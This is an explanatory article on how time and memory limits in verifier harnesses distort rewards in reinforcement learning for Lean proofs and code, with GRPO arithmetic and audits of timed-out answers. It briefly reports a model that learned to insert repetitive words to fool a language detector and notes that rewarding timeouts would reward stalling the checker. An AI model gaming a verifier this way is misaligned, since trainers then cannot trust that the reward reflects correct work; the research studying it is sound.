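# Timeouts and resource limits on verifiers as unintended reward shaping

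## How a limit on checking becomes part of the reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes code or a formal proof, and a second program, the verifier, tests the code or checks the proof. The result is the reward the model learns from. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to grade the answers by hand. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the method as central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

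The harness, which is the code around a verifier, stops any check that exceeds a set amount of time or memory, and usually gives the answer the same score as a wrong one. Engineers choose these limits to keep training affordable. But the model learns from whatever score the harness returns, and that score now depends on how much time or memory the check needed as well as on whether the answer was right. Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to steer the learner toward a goal, and a limit on checking adds such a term unintentionally.

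### From an answer to an update

Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every line of a mathematical argument. Each training step begins with 128 problems. The model samples eight complete answers, called rollouts, to each problem, for a total of 1,024. The harness extracts the proof from each rollout, passes it to Lean and turns the outcome into a number. A training algorithm then compares the numbers and adjusts the model's weights, and the next step starts from the adjusted model.

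For outcomes that are a plain yes or no, Bista writes the reward as

R(x, y) = 1{Verifier(x, y) = correct}

where x is the problem and y the answer. The symbol 1{...} equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

The training algorithm in this case is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, needs a second neural network to predict how much reward the model can expect on a given problem. GRPO takes the average reward of the rollouts for that problem instead. The advantage of rollout i is

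A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation. If the advantage is positive, the update makes the rollout more likely. If it is negative, the update makes the rollout less likely.

A single number therefore guides the update to every token of an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. Bista treats this as the main weakness of rewards that arrive only at the end, since they don't identify which step made the answer succeed or fail. A limit on checking makes this weakness worse. If a correct proof gets no reward because Lean took too long on one line, the update lowers the probability of the other lines as well as the slow one.

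### What the harness limits, and why

The most familiar limit is on wall-clock time, the time from the start of a check to its end. It is easy to enforce, but it includes time spent waiting for a busy machine. A limit on processor time counts only the seconds a processor spends on the program, so it is less sensitive to other work on the same machine. It will not stop a program that sleeps or waits for input, so a wall-clock limit is still needed. A memory limit caps how much data the program may hold at once. If a program tries to exceed the cap, it gets an error or the operating system kills it. A limit on captured output caps how much printed text the harness keeps for comparison with the expected answer, because a program that prints without end could fill the disk. Lean can also stop after a fixed amount of its own work, which it counts in heartbeats.

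Some limit is unavoidable because models sometimes write loops that never end, and no general method can tell in advance whether an arbitrary program will stop. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) cites infinite loops and runaway memory use as the reason for the limits in its sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model's code runs.

The other reason for limiting checks is that training has to wait for them. GRPO needs the rewards of the whole group to compute an advantage, and training usually updates the model only after the entire batch has been scored, so one slow check can hold up a thousand finished ones. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, verification takes little time on average but has a long tail of slow cases. Milikic and colleagues check proofs with 64 parallel Lean processes and a limit of 60 seconds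 per proof, and scoring one batch takes about 420 seconds of a 1,050-second training step. Going from 32 to 64 processes raised throughput by 15%, and going to 96 added less than 1%, which is consistent with the slowest checks determining how long a batch takes.

The limit caps the delay. With 64 processes and 1,024 proofs, each process handles 16 proofs on average. If every check ran to the limit, the batch would take 16 minutes with a 60-second limit per proof and 2 hours 40 minutes with a 600-second limit.

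The case for having a limit is strong, but it does not settle what the harness should return when a check reaches that limit. Bista gives a small teaching example, a function that saves the model's program next to its tests and runs the tests with a three-second limit. It returns 1.0 if the tests pass, and 0.0 if a test fails or the time runs out. The function therefore returns the same number for a correctness failure (a wrong result or an error within the limits) and a resource-limit failure (an answer that ran over them).

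Scoring a timeout as a failure is a design choice, even when it is only the default in an exception handler, and other designs separate the two. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains a model to judge code by running it, and sets budgets for the model's own working session. A rollout that exhausts its token budget gets zero reward, while one that exceeds its wall-clock budget is excluded from the update. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), on a coding agent that works under turn and wall-clock budgets, takes a similar approach to broken tasks. Its pipeline tests all 14,601 task environments before training and removes the faulty ones, so that their faults do not enter the reward as zeros. The check marked 6.9% of the instances in its TMax task set as invalid.

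### The reward with the limit written in

Suppose the trainer wants correct answers and nothing else. The intended reward is

R_intended = 1[correct]

and the reward that the harness pays is

R_actual = 1[correct and cost ≤ L]

where the cost is the time, memory or output that the check uses and L is the limit. The two rewards agree on every wrong answer and on every correct answer that is cheap to check. They disagree only on correct answers that cost more than L. Each of those is a false negative, a correct answer that the verifier scores as failed. False negatives need not be rare among timeouts: in an audit by Milikic and colleagues, more than half of the timed-out proofs that a longer check could settle were valid.

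The time needed to check an answer depends on the execution environment as well as the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) ran the same sets of solutions in two environments, one of them a local sandbox. With a timeout of 10 seconds, the results were close because almost all correct solutions had time to finish. At 0.1 seconds, the local sandbox passed many more programs because identical programs had shorter measured run times there. Machine load can similarly change the result from one run to the next. A correct program that finishes in time on six runs out of ten earns an average reward of 0.6, but any single rollout gets 1 or 0 by chance.

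Whether R_actual distorts the intended reward depends on where L comes from. In a programming contest, the time limit is part of the task. The problem statement gives it, and the organisers choose it so that inefficient algorithms fail on the largest inputs. A program that exceeds the limit has not solved the problem, so the intended reward is 1[correct and cost ≤ L], and a harness that enforces L faithfully does not distort it. The same is true of training meant to produce fast code.

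A valid Lean proof is valid whether it takes 59 seconds to check or 61, so a time limit on checking it reflects only how much computing the trainer wants to pay for.

Many set-ups mix the two. If the task allows a time T and the harness has a budget B, an answer earns its reward only when it stays within the smaller of them. A budget well above T does no harm. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* follows contest practice in setting a timeout for each problem, but its timeouts lie between 10 and 30 seconds, and their stated aim is to spare correct but slow solutions while avoiding long waits, so they are budgets in the form of a contest rule. A contest limit can also become a budget. Contest organisers calibrate limits for their own machines, often with compiled languages in mind. A harness that applies the same number of seconds to Python programs on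 a crowded server is therefore stricter than the contest was, and the extra strictness acts as an unintended budget.

### Eight rollouts for one problem

In a group of eight rollouts on a problem where the limit is only a budget, three might be correct and quick to check, two correct but over the limit, and three wrong.

| Rollouts | Reward, no limit | Advantage, no limit | Reward, with limit | Advantage, with limit |
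|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct and fast | 1 | +0.77 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 2 correct and slow | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 3 wrong | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.77 |

Without the limit, five of the eight rollouts earn 1. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), about 0.484, so a slow correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77. With the limit, only three rollouts earn 1. The mean falls to 0.375, the standard deviation happens to stay the same, and the slow correct answer's advantage becomes (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. The update now makes that answer less likely instead of more likely, with the same weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a shortcut that confirms the figures. When rewards take only two values, a rewarded rollout's advantage is the square root of the number of failures divided by the number of successes, which is √(3/5) = 0.77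 without the limit and √(5/3) = 1.29 with it.

The limit also changes the other rows. The three wrong answers are penalized less, at −0.77 instead of −1.29, because two correct answers are now marked as failures too. The fast correct answers are weighted more heavily. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* warns that a correct rollout in a mostly failing group gets a disproportionately large share of the update, and a limit makes groups appear to be mostly failing.

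A harder problem might get two slow correct answers and six wrong ones. Without a limit, the correct answers have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so the model learns a good deal from this group. With the limit, all eight rewards are zero, just as they would be if the model never solved the problem, so every advantage is zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states the general rule that a group whose rewards are all equal contributes no gradient. It also describes GRPO as a natural curriculum, since learning concentrates on problems that the model solves some of the time. Under a limit, learning concentrates on problems that the model solves within L some of the time.

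Suppose that on some problem the model gives a fast correct answer 10% of the time, a slow correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. The chance that none of eight rollouts earns a reward is 0.9⁸, or 43%, with the limit and 0.6⁸, or under 2%, without it. When none does, the compute used to generate the rollouts is also wasted. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates this waste with a hard question on which all eight rollouts fail.

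On easy problems, the limit creates a training signal where there should be none. If all eight answers are correct and three are slow to check, GRPO without a limit doesn't update the model. With the limit, the fast answers get an advantage of +0.77 and the slow ones −1.29, so the entire update pushes the model towards answers that are quick to check.

Even a small timeout penalty can make training favour wrong answers, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. The GRPO settings of Milikic and colleagues include a separate penalty of 0.02 for a verification timeout, compared with a reward of 1. If a harness subtracts 0.02 from the zero that a timed-out answer already gets, then in the group of two slow correct and six quickly refuted answers, the correct answers get −0.02 and the wrong ones get 0. After standardisation, the correct answers have an advantage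 of −1.73 and the wrong ones +0.58, so training favours the wrong answers. Without the penalty, all eight rewards would be zero and the group would provide no learning signal. A penalty of 0.0002 would give the same advantages as 0.02.

### Where repeated updates lead

A single update gives only a direction. To see where training would settle, one can use the objective that Bista gives for reasoning models, which balances reward against drift from the starting model:

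J = E[ R(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to problem x, π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, and E is the average over the trained model's answers. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models differ, and β sets the size of the penalty on it.

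For one problem the best distribution follows in a few lines. Maximise the sum over answers of π(R − β log(π/π_ref)) on the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each answer equal to a common constant gives log(π/π_ref) = R/β + constant, and so

π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by e², about 7.39, and a reward of 0 leaves the weight unchanged. Dividing all the weights by their total then makes them add up to 1 again.

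The problem above starts with 10% fast correct, 30% slow correct and 60% wrong. The weights become 0.74, 0.30 and 0.60 with the limit, and 0.74, 2.22 and 0.60 without it.

| Share of answers | Before training | Optimum with limit | Optimum without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fast | 10% | 45% | 21% |
| Correct and slow | 30% | 18% | 62% |
| Wrong | 60% | 37% | 17% |
| All correct answers | 40% | 63% | 83% |

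An engineer watching the success rate that the harness measures will see it rise in both cases, from 10% to 45% with the limit and from 40% to 83% without it. The first curve doesn't show that the model trained with the limit ends up correct twenty points less often than the one trained without it. With the limit, slow correct answers fall from 30% to 18% over training. They remain exactly half as common as wrong answers because both receive the same reward.

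If some correct answer fits within the limit, stronger optimisation will shift the model towards it. At β = 0.25, which gives reward more weight relative to drift, total correctness reaches 91% with the limit and 97% without, narrowing the gap to about seven points. If no correct answer fits, no value of β helps. Starting from 40% slow correct and 60% wrong, the optimum with the limit is the same as the starting mix, while the optimum without it at β = 0.5 is again 83% correct. This arithmetic treats each problem separately. A real model uses the same weights for all problems, so pressure against slow methods on problems that have a fast solution may carry over to problems that have none.

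### Why the limit can change the best policy

Researchers have long known that added rewards can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of university slides, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. One step forward and one step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent earns more by repeating them forever than by reaching the goal.

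Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that comes one step later. Their theorem is that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. They also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, any other change of this type may make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes something further about the environment. On the bicycle, a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward takes 3 away for each step back, and circling no longer pays.

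The proof relies on a cancellation, which Bahrpeyma (2026) writes out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Along a path from state s₀ to state s_T, the discounted terms add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) because the intermediate terms cancel. For tasks that end, the final state is usually required to have potential zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why: each move takes back the potential that the previous move added, but no move follows the final state to take back its potential. With that potential set to zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in the same state.

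For a model that writes an answer token by token, s₀ is the problem and the final state is the finished answer. A potential-based term must therefore add the same total to every answer to that problem. The limit adds

R_actual − R_intended = −1[correct and cost > L]

which is 0 for a fast correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for a slow correct answer. No choice of potential produces those three totals from one starting point. One could assign a potential of −1 to the end state of each slow correct answer, but the condition on final states exists to rule that out.

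In the GRPO example, adding a constant to all eight rewards raises the group mean by the same amount, so the advantages do not change. In the KL example, adding a constant multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels. The limit's effect does not cancel because it subtracts 1 from the rewards of only two of the eight rollouts.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that for rewards that lack the potential form, there is no guarantee that the best policy stays the best. This does not mean that a limit always does harm. If a problem has a fast correct answer, a policy that always gives it is optimal with or without the limit. The limit only excludes from the optimal set those policies that sometimes give slow correct answers. But if every correct answer runs over the limit, all policies earn zero, and the reward does not distinguish a model that is always wrong from one that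 is always right.

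## What timed-out answers turn out to be

A limit on checking distorts the intended reward only when correct answers take too long to check. These answers can't be counted from the harness's records, which end at the limit. Two research teams therefore rechecked timed-out answers with far more time. One team, at the Swiss university EPFL, worked on Lean proofs, and the other, mostly at Meta's research lab FAIR, worked on solutions to programming-contest problems.

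### A timeout is a missing verdict

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know its value only in part. A check that reaches its time limit, L, produces a censored observation. Let T be the time the check needs and V its verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. If T ≤ L, the check finishes and returns V. If T > L, the check is cut off, so T is known only to be larger than L, and V is unknown. Scoring the answer zero treats this unknown V as 0.

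Researchers who compare solvers have long faced a similar gap. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) describes a run stopped at a cap as right-censored, meaning the cap is only a lower bound on the true run time. It notes that most earlier work had treated such runs as if they finished at the cap. *SATzilla* (2011), on a system that picks a solver for each logic problem, instead fits a statistical model that repeatedly estimates how long the stopped runs would have taken, given that they reached the cap. *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021) describes another common convention, which is to record the run time as ten times the cap.

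All these methods fill in a missing run time, whereas a harness that scores timeouts as failures fills in a missing verdict. How long a check has run may be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. Scoring timeouts as failures is sound only if timed-out answers are nearly always wrong.

Rerunning timed-out answers with the limit raised from L to L′ recovers the verdict of every answer that needs more than L but no more than L′. Answers that need longer still time out, and because some programs never stop, no finite limit is guaranteed to produce a verdict for every answer. A recovered verdict does not prove that the answer was slow, because the first run can also time out when the machine is busy.

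### Lean proofs with ten times the limit

Milikic and colleagues at EPFL audited 24,576 rollouts, the number that 24 of their training steps produce. Lean finished checking 23,489 of them within 60 seconds and accepted 63.9% of those. The harness could not extract any Lean code from another 217. The remaining 870, or 3.5% of the total, timed out, and the team rechecked them with a 600-second limit.

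| Outcome at 600 seconds | Proofs | Share of timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 463 | 53.2% |
| Invalid | 334 | 38.4% |
| Still unresolved | 73 | 8.4% |

Among the 797 proofs that the recheck settled, 58.1% were valid. The other 73 are the slowest, so their valid share may differ. The valid share of all 870 timeouts is between 53% (463/870), if none of the 73 is valid, and 62% (536/870), if all of them are. Zero was therefore the wrong score for more than half of the timeouts. Full reward for every timeout would have been right more often, but it would also reward the model for stalling the checker.

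The same counts show that a timeout is only weak evidence against a proof, though the reward treats it as conclusive. Of the 23,489 proofs with a verdict, about 15,010 were valid and 8,480 invalid. Adding the settled timeouts gives about 15,470 valid and 8,810 invalid proofs. The time limit stopped 463 of the valid ones, or 3.0%, and 334 of the invalid ones, or 3.8%. A timeout should therefore multiply the odds that a proof is valid by 3.0/3.8, or about 0.8. The factor could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.9, depending on how many of the 73 unresolved proofs are valid.

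The 3.0% is also the false-negative rate that the limit causes, meaning the share of proofs known to be valid that earned no reward. It rises to 3.4% if all the unresolved proofs are valid. About 9,570 rollouts had no valid verdict within the limit, and roughly one in twenty of them contained a valid proof. That share is small by the standards of other verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, includes an audit of 226,000 mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Of those answers, 38.5% were correct, most often written in a form that the checker did not recognise.

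Milikic and colleagues report how the 870 rechecks ended but not how long each took, so it is unclear how many of the valid proofs a 90-second limit would have recovered. The share of valid proofs may also be understated. When the team collected proofs for its benchmark, it also capped Lean's work at 800,000 heartbeats, and Lean reports an error when a proof exceeds that cap. If the recheck kept the cap, some of the 334 proofs counted as invalid may have been correct proofs that ran out of heartbeats.

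The rate of timeouts also varies between collections of proofs. For the benchmark, three publicly available provers wrote 81,660 candidate proofs, and the team allowed 180 seconds per command. Only 418 candidates, about 0.5%, timed out. The team left these unlabeled instead of calling them invalid, which avoids guessing whether they are valid but excludes the slowest proofs from the benchmark.

### When the loss falls on one kind of proof

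If timeouts struck valid proofs at random, a 3% loss would hardly matter. Gupta and Joshi give the standard result for random errors. With a false-positive rate ρ⁺ and a false-negative rate ρ⁻ that do not depend on anything else about the answer, the average learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

when the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, adds a further factor. With ρ⁻ = 0.03 and no false positives, J is 0.97, and the model learns about 3% more slowly.

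Except when a busy machine causes them, timeouts fall on proofs that take long to check. They are therefore not random in this sense, and a model can learn to write fewer such proofs. Suppose that proofs relying on a heavy automated search made up 4% of the valid proofs in the audit, about 620, and accounted for all 463 recovered timeouts. Three in four of these proofs would then have gone unrewarded, while the average loss across all valid proofs stayed at 3%. This breakdown is invented, but it is consistent with the audit's totals.

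The lost proofs can also be concentrated on a few problems. At eight rollouts per problem, 24,576 rollouts cover 3,072 problems. If the 463 lost proofs were spread across 463 problems, each problem would lose one correct rollout, and most of those groups would still give a useful signal. If they were as concentrated as possible, they would account for all eight rollouts on about 58 problems, 2% of the total, and the model would learn nothing from those problems. The actual distribution presumably lies between these extremes, since rollouts for the same problem tend to involve the same heavy computations. For rule-based answer checkers, Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between failures within groups of eight rollouts, though they add that shared difficulty may explain part of it.

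Their survey also includes a language model that judged answers without an answer key. It rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, a difference that an average would hide. A time limit didn't cause these errors. But if hard theorems need proofs that are slow to check, a time limit would produce the same pattern, and correct answers would go unrewarded where they are already scarce.

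In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how such systematic errors affect training. They trained two small models to add several decimal numbers, a task where the true answer is always known, and deliberately built errors into the verifier. One version rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The model first dropped the mark and then improved, ending close to the performance of the model trained without verifier errors. A harsher version rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Training slowed but recovered.

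For time limits, these results are reassuring only where the model can avoid the timeout by answering differently. A sum can always be written in another format, but a theorem may have no proof that Lean checks quickly. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer from some domain, the model gets no useful signal there, and training on that domain can at best reach a plateau. Where a quicker proof does exist, the time limit changes what the model writes. According to *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), discarding overly complex proofs biases training towards shorter ones.

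### Programs with 100 times the limit

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable audit on programs. They had trained models to solve contest problems under six versions of the reward, which differed in the maximum size of the test inputs. They did so in three settings: the model only reasoned before answering, could also run Python, or worked in a full terminal. They then reran each program that had failed on a resource limit in evaluation, giving it 100 times as much time.

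Between 16% and 40% of these programs passed every test, depending on the setting and the reward. Another 5% to 14% ran out of memory, and between 42% and 68% still did not finish. Adding up the six rewards within each setting gives these counts:

| Setting | Programs re-run | Passed all tests | Wrong answer | Out of memory | Still timed out | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 863 | 316 | 28 | 62 | 418 | 39 |
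| With Python | 702 | 164 | 35 | 73 | 402 | 28 |
| With a terminal | 622 | 172 | 23 | 52 | 341 | 34 |
| Total | 2,187 | 652 | 86 | 187 | 1,161 | 101 |

Overall, 30% passed and 53% still timed out. Between 30% and 96% of the failures were therefore correct programs, depending on whether all the programs without a final verdict are wrong or all are right. This range is much wider than the one calculated the same way for the Lean proofs. Raising the budget a hundredfold settled fewer cases here than raising it tenfold did for Lean, probably because an inefficient algorithm can slow down enormously as its input grows.

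Among the 738 programs that either passed or gave a wrong answer, 88% passed, compared with 58% of the settled Lean proofs. Much of that difference may come from the test harness. Zheng and colleagues sort the tests by input size and stop at the first failure, so a program that reaches its time limit has already answered all the smaller tests correctly. Many wrong programs fail one of those smaller tests before they can time out. A Lean proof has no easier tests to pass first.

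A program can also pass the tests without being correct. *Beyond the Verdict* includes a contest submission that got full marks on the official tests but exceeded the time limit on a new input. All 200,000 players in that input tied, which made the program run 40 billion loop steps. Another accepted submission gave a wrong answer because it used a valid value as a special marker.

A contest's time limit is part of the task, so the 652 slow programs are not false negatives in the same sense as the 463 proofs. For that reason, Zheng and colleagues never reclassify a re-run program as solved. The slow programs would be false negatives only for a trainer who wanted correct code at any speed.

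### Asking a language model about the rest

Zheng and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude-4.5-Sonnet to classify the programs that had run out of memory, timed out again or failed in some other way. They asked it whether each program was logically correct but naive or contained a bug, took the majority of several answers per program, and reviewed disagreements by hand. After both stages, between 5% and 32% of the original resource-limit failures counted as correctness failures.

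This second stage covers 1,449 of the 2,187 programs, about two thirds. The final counts include 86 wrong answers found by running the code. Only the language model identified the other 293 bugs, which amount to 20% of the programs it judged. The rate varies sharply between conditions. Among programs written with Python by the model trained on the smallest tests, the judge found about one bug in 103. Among those written in a terminal by the model trained on all tests, it found 18 in 46. The counts are not enough to tell whether the models differ that much or the judge missed bugs in one kind of program that it caught in another.

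A majority vote does not remove the doubt, because voting helps only when the voters make different errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as two independent votes, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates the equivalent of 3.5 independent votes for a panel of ten. Repeated samples from one model probably share even more errors than different models do, and a manual review of disagreements will not catch a mistake that all the samples share. A useful check would be to give the judge the 738 programs that the re-run had already settled and count its errors.

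The judgments are good enough for checking whether hidden bugs could explain the differences between training conditions, which is how Zheng and colleagues used them. The ordering of the conditions stayed the same after the relabelling. For estimating how many unfinished programs are correct, the figures are much weaker than the results of running the code.

### What one label covers

Some programs that time out would run out of memory if given more time. Suppose a program stores 20 MB more every second under a memory cap of 1,024 MB and a time limit of 10 seconds. The harness stops it at 10 seconds, when it holds only 200 MB, and records a timeout. With 100 times the time, it would hit the memory cap after about 51 seconds. Zheng and colleagues found this among programs that build large lookup tables or store whole search trees. More time alone would not have earned these programs a reward,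 but running out of memory does not show whether their logic was right.

Programs that still time out after the longer run are harder to interpret, because a correct program can also take too long to finish. Zheng and colleagues reproduce one that looks for the largest palindrome with n digits that is divisible by k, where n can be as large as 100,000. It starts from a number made only of nines and works downwards. At that length, with k = 5, the palindrome must end in 5 and therefore also begin with 5, so the program has to step through about 4 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁹⁹ candidates to reach it. The program would eventually return the right answer, but no practical time limit is long enough for it to do so. Another program in the same paper, which tracks remainders instead, takes 0.15 seconds on that input.

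A timeout can come from a correct answer that needs a little more time, a wrong answer that is also slow, a program about to exhaust its memory, or one that will not finish in any useful time. These call for different responses from a trainer, but the usual harness records only the first limit the program hits. The harness in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) discards even more. It runs each program on up to three tests, with five seconds for each, and if the program fails several, it ranks a timeout above a wrong answer. A program that prints a wrong answer on one test and times out on another is therefore recorded as a timeout.

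## Time limits on program tests: which programs training comes to favour

A time limit rejects a slow program only if at least one test is large enough to push it past the limit. Test size therefore determines which programs a given limit excludes, and so which programs training makes more common.

### How test size and time limit act together

Consider the task of checking whether a list contains the same number twice. A simple program compares every number with every other, which takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Computer scientists call such a program quadratic. A better program sorts the list and compares neighbours, which takes about n log₂ n steps. On a machine that carries out ten million steps a second, the two take this long:

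| Numbers in the list | Sorting program | Quadratic program |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 s | 0.1 s |
| 10,000 | 0.01 s | 10 s |
| 100,000 | 0.2 s | 1,000 s |
| 1,000,000 | 2 s | 28 hours |

Under a two-second limit, the quadratic program can handle about 4,500 numbers and the sorting program about a million. Both programs pass and earn the same reward if the largest test has 1,000 numbers, but only the sorting program passes if it has 100,000. Raising the limit tenfold lets the quadratic program handle only about three times as many numbers, and it would need a limit 500 times as long to pass the test with 100,000.

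Small tests therefore have much the same effect as a generous time limit, but no single change to the limit reproduces that effect, because smaller inputs speed up some programs more than others. Cutting the largest list from 100,000 numbers to 1,000 makes the quadratic program 10,000 times faster and the sorting program only about 170 times faster. Small tests also miss programs that go wrong only on large inputs.

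### Training with six sizes of test

Zheng and colleagues, whose study appeared in May 2026, trained a separate model under each of the six rewards mentioned in the previous section. Five of these rewards use only some of the tests:

R_k(y) = 1[program y passes every test whose input is shorter than 10^k characters]

where k runs from 2 to 6. The sixth reward uses all the tests. The experiment varies the size of the tests, not the time limit. Within each setting, every run starts from the same model and uses the same training problems.

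The team ran this sweep on a 32-billion-parameter model in the three settings described earlier, allowing up to six calls to the Python tool and up to 72 turns in the terminal. It also trained a 7B model in the reasoning-only setting. Each problem got 16 rollouts, and the advantage was the reward minus the group mean, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The team then tested every model on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, using all of each problem's tests.

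The six rewards are nested, so a program that earns the reward under one of them also earns it under every version with smaller tests. Even so, training on all the tests did not produce a model at least as good in every respect as the others.

The number of characters in a test is only a rough measure of how demanding it is. A hundred nine-digit numbers fill about 1,000 characters, and the quadratic program above processes them in a millisecond. But in the palindrome problem described earlier, the most demanding inputs are just two numbers, such as 100000 and 5, which fit into eight characters. On a problem like that, even the reward with the smallest tests strongly favours fast programs.

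As the training tests grew, fewer of the models' answers exceeded a time or memory limit in evaluation:

| Training inputs up to | Reasoning only | With Python | With a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | 153 | 140 | 139 |
| 1,000 characters | 167 | 139 | 131 |
| 10,000 characters | 157 | 126 | 114 |
| 100,000 characters | 158 | 109 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 characters | 124 | 99 | 80 |
| No maximum | 104 | 89 | 69 |

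From the smallest tests to the full set, the count falls by about a third with reasoning only and by half with a terminal. With reasoning only, nearly all of the fall comes from tests with more than 100,000 characters. With a terminal, the fall starts with much smaller tests, perhaps because the model can time its own program before submitting it. All six runs in the Python setting began from a model that already timed its programs on large inputs, because an earlier round of training had given full reward only to correct answers that used a stress-testing tool.

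To check that the pattern was not due to chance, the team repeated three of the reasoning-only conditions with three random seeds each. These are the 32B model's results on hard problems, with the standard deviation across seeds:

| Training tests | Resource-limit failures | Correctness failures |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs up to 1,000 characters | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 37.5% ± 0.7 |
| All tests | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |

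Training on all the tests halved the resource-limit failures, but correctness failures rose by 11.5 points. The share of problems solved was almost the same, at 61.7% for the model trained on small tests and 61.6% for the model trained on all of them. A caption in the paper lists these percentages as results for the hard problems, but they must describe the whole benchmark. The two types of failure account for more than half of the answers to hard problems, and elsewhere the paper gives a baseline of 61.5% for the whole benchmark and 29.2% for its hard part. The solve rate on the hard problems alone also stayed nearly flat across the six rewards.

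The six reasoning-only models had similar failure rates after 400 training steps, but by step 3,600 the rates had spread out in order of test size. When the model trained on the smallest tests exceeded a limit on a hard problem, the model trained on all the tests gave a wrong answer or crashed on the same problem 43.7% of the time.

With the 32B model, the trade-off appears only on hard problems, while with the 7B model it already appears on medium-difficulty ones.

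### Why fewer timeouts did not mean more solved problems

A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the model can attempt a problem in two ways. A simple method gives a correct program 70% of the time, but the program is always too slow for the largest tests. An efficient method gives a correct and fast program 10% of the time and a wrong one otherwise.

| Method | Average reward, small tests | Average reward, all tests |
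|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.7 | 0 |
| Efficient | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Training favours the simple method when it uses only small tests and the efficient method when it uses all the tests. If 100 simple programs were evaluated on all the tests, 70 would exceed a resource limit and 30 would fail on correctness. Of 100 efficient attempts, 10 would solve the problem and 90 would fail on correctness. Switching from the simple method to the efficient one therefore removes 70 resource-limit failures but adds only 10 solutions.

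If the efficient method worked 90% of the time, it would earn more than the simple one under either reward, and the choice of tests would matter much less. This fits the finding that the trade-off appears only near the limit of what a model can do. Scoring slow and wrong programs alike also removes the incentive to fall back on the simple method when the efficient one is beyond the model, because with all the tests in use, a simple program that is correct but slow earns no more than a failed attempt at an efficient one.

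That fallback is sometimes the right choice. Zheng and colleagues show both models' work on a problem in which horizontal bars fall down a grid until they come to rest. Both models first try to compute the final positions in a single pass and get the sample case wrong. On its fifth tool call, the model trained on small tests switches to moving the bars down one row at a time, and all five of its answers pass. The model trained on all the tests tries only variants of the single pass in its six calls, and all five of its answers are wrong.

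The successful program should have been too slow. The problem allows grids of 200,000 rows and 200,000 columns, and a single bar as wide as the grid could take 4 × 10¹⁰ cell checks to fall from top to bottom. Since the program passed, the benchmark's tests for this problem apparently include no such case.

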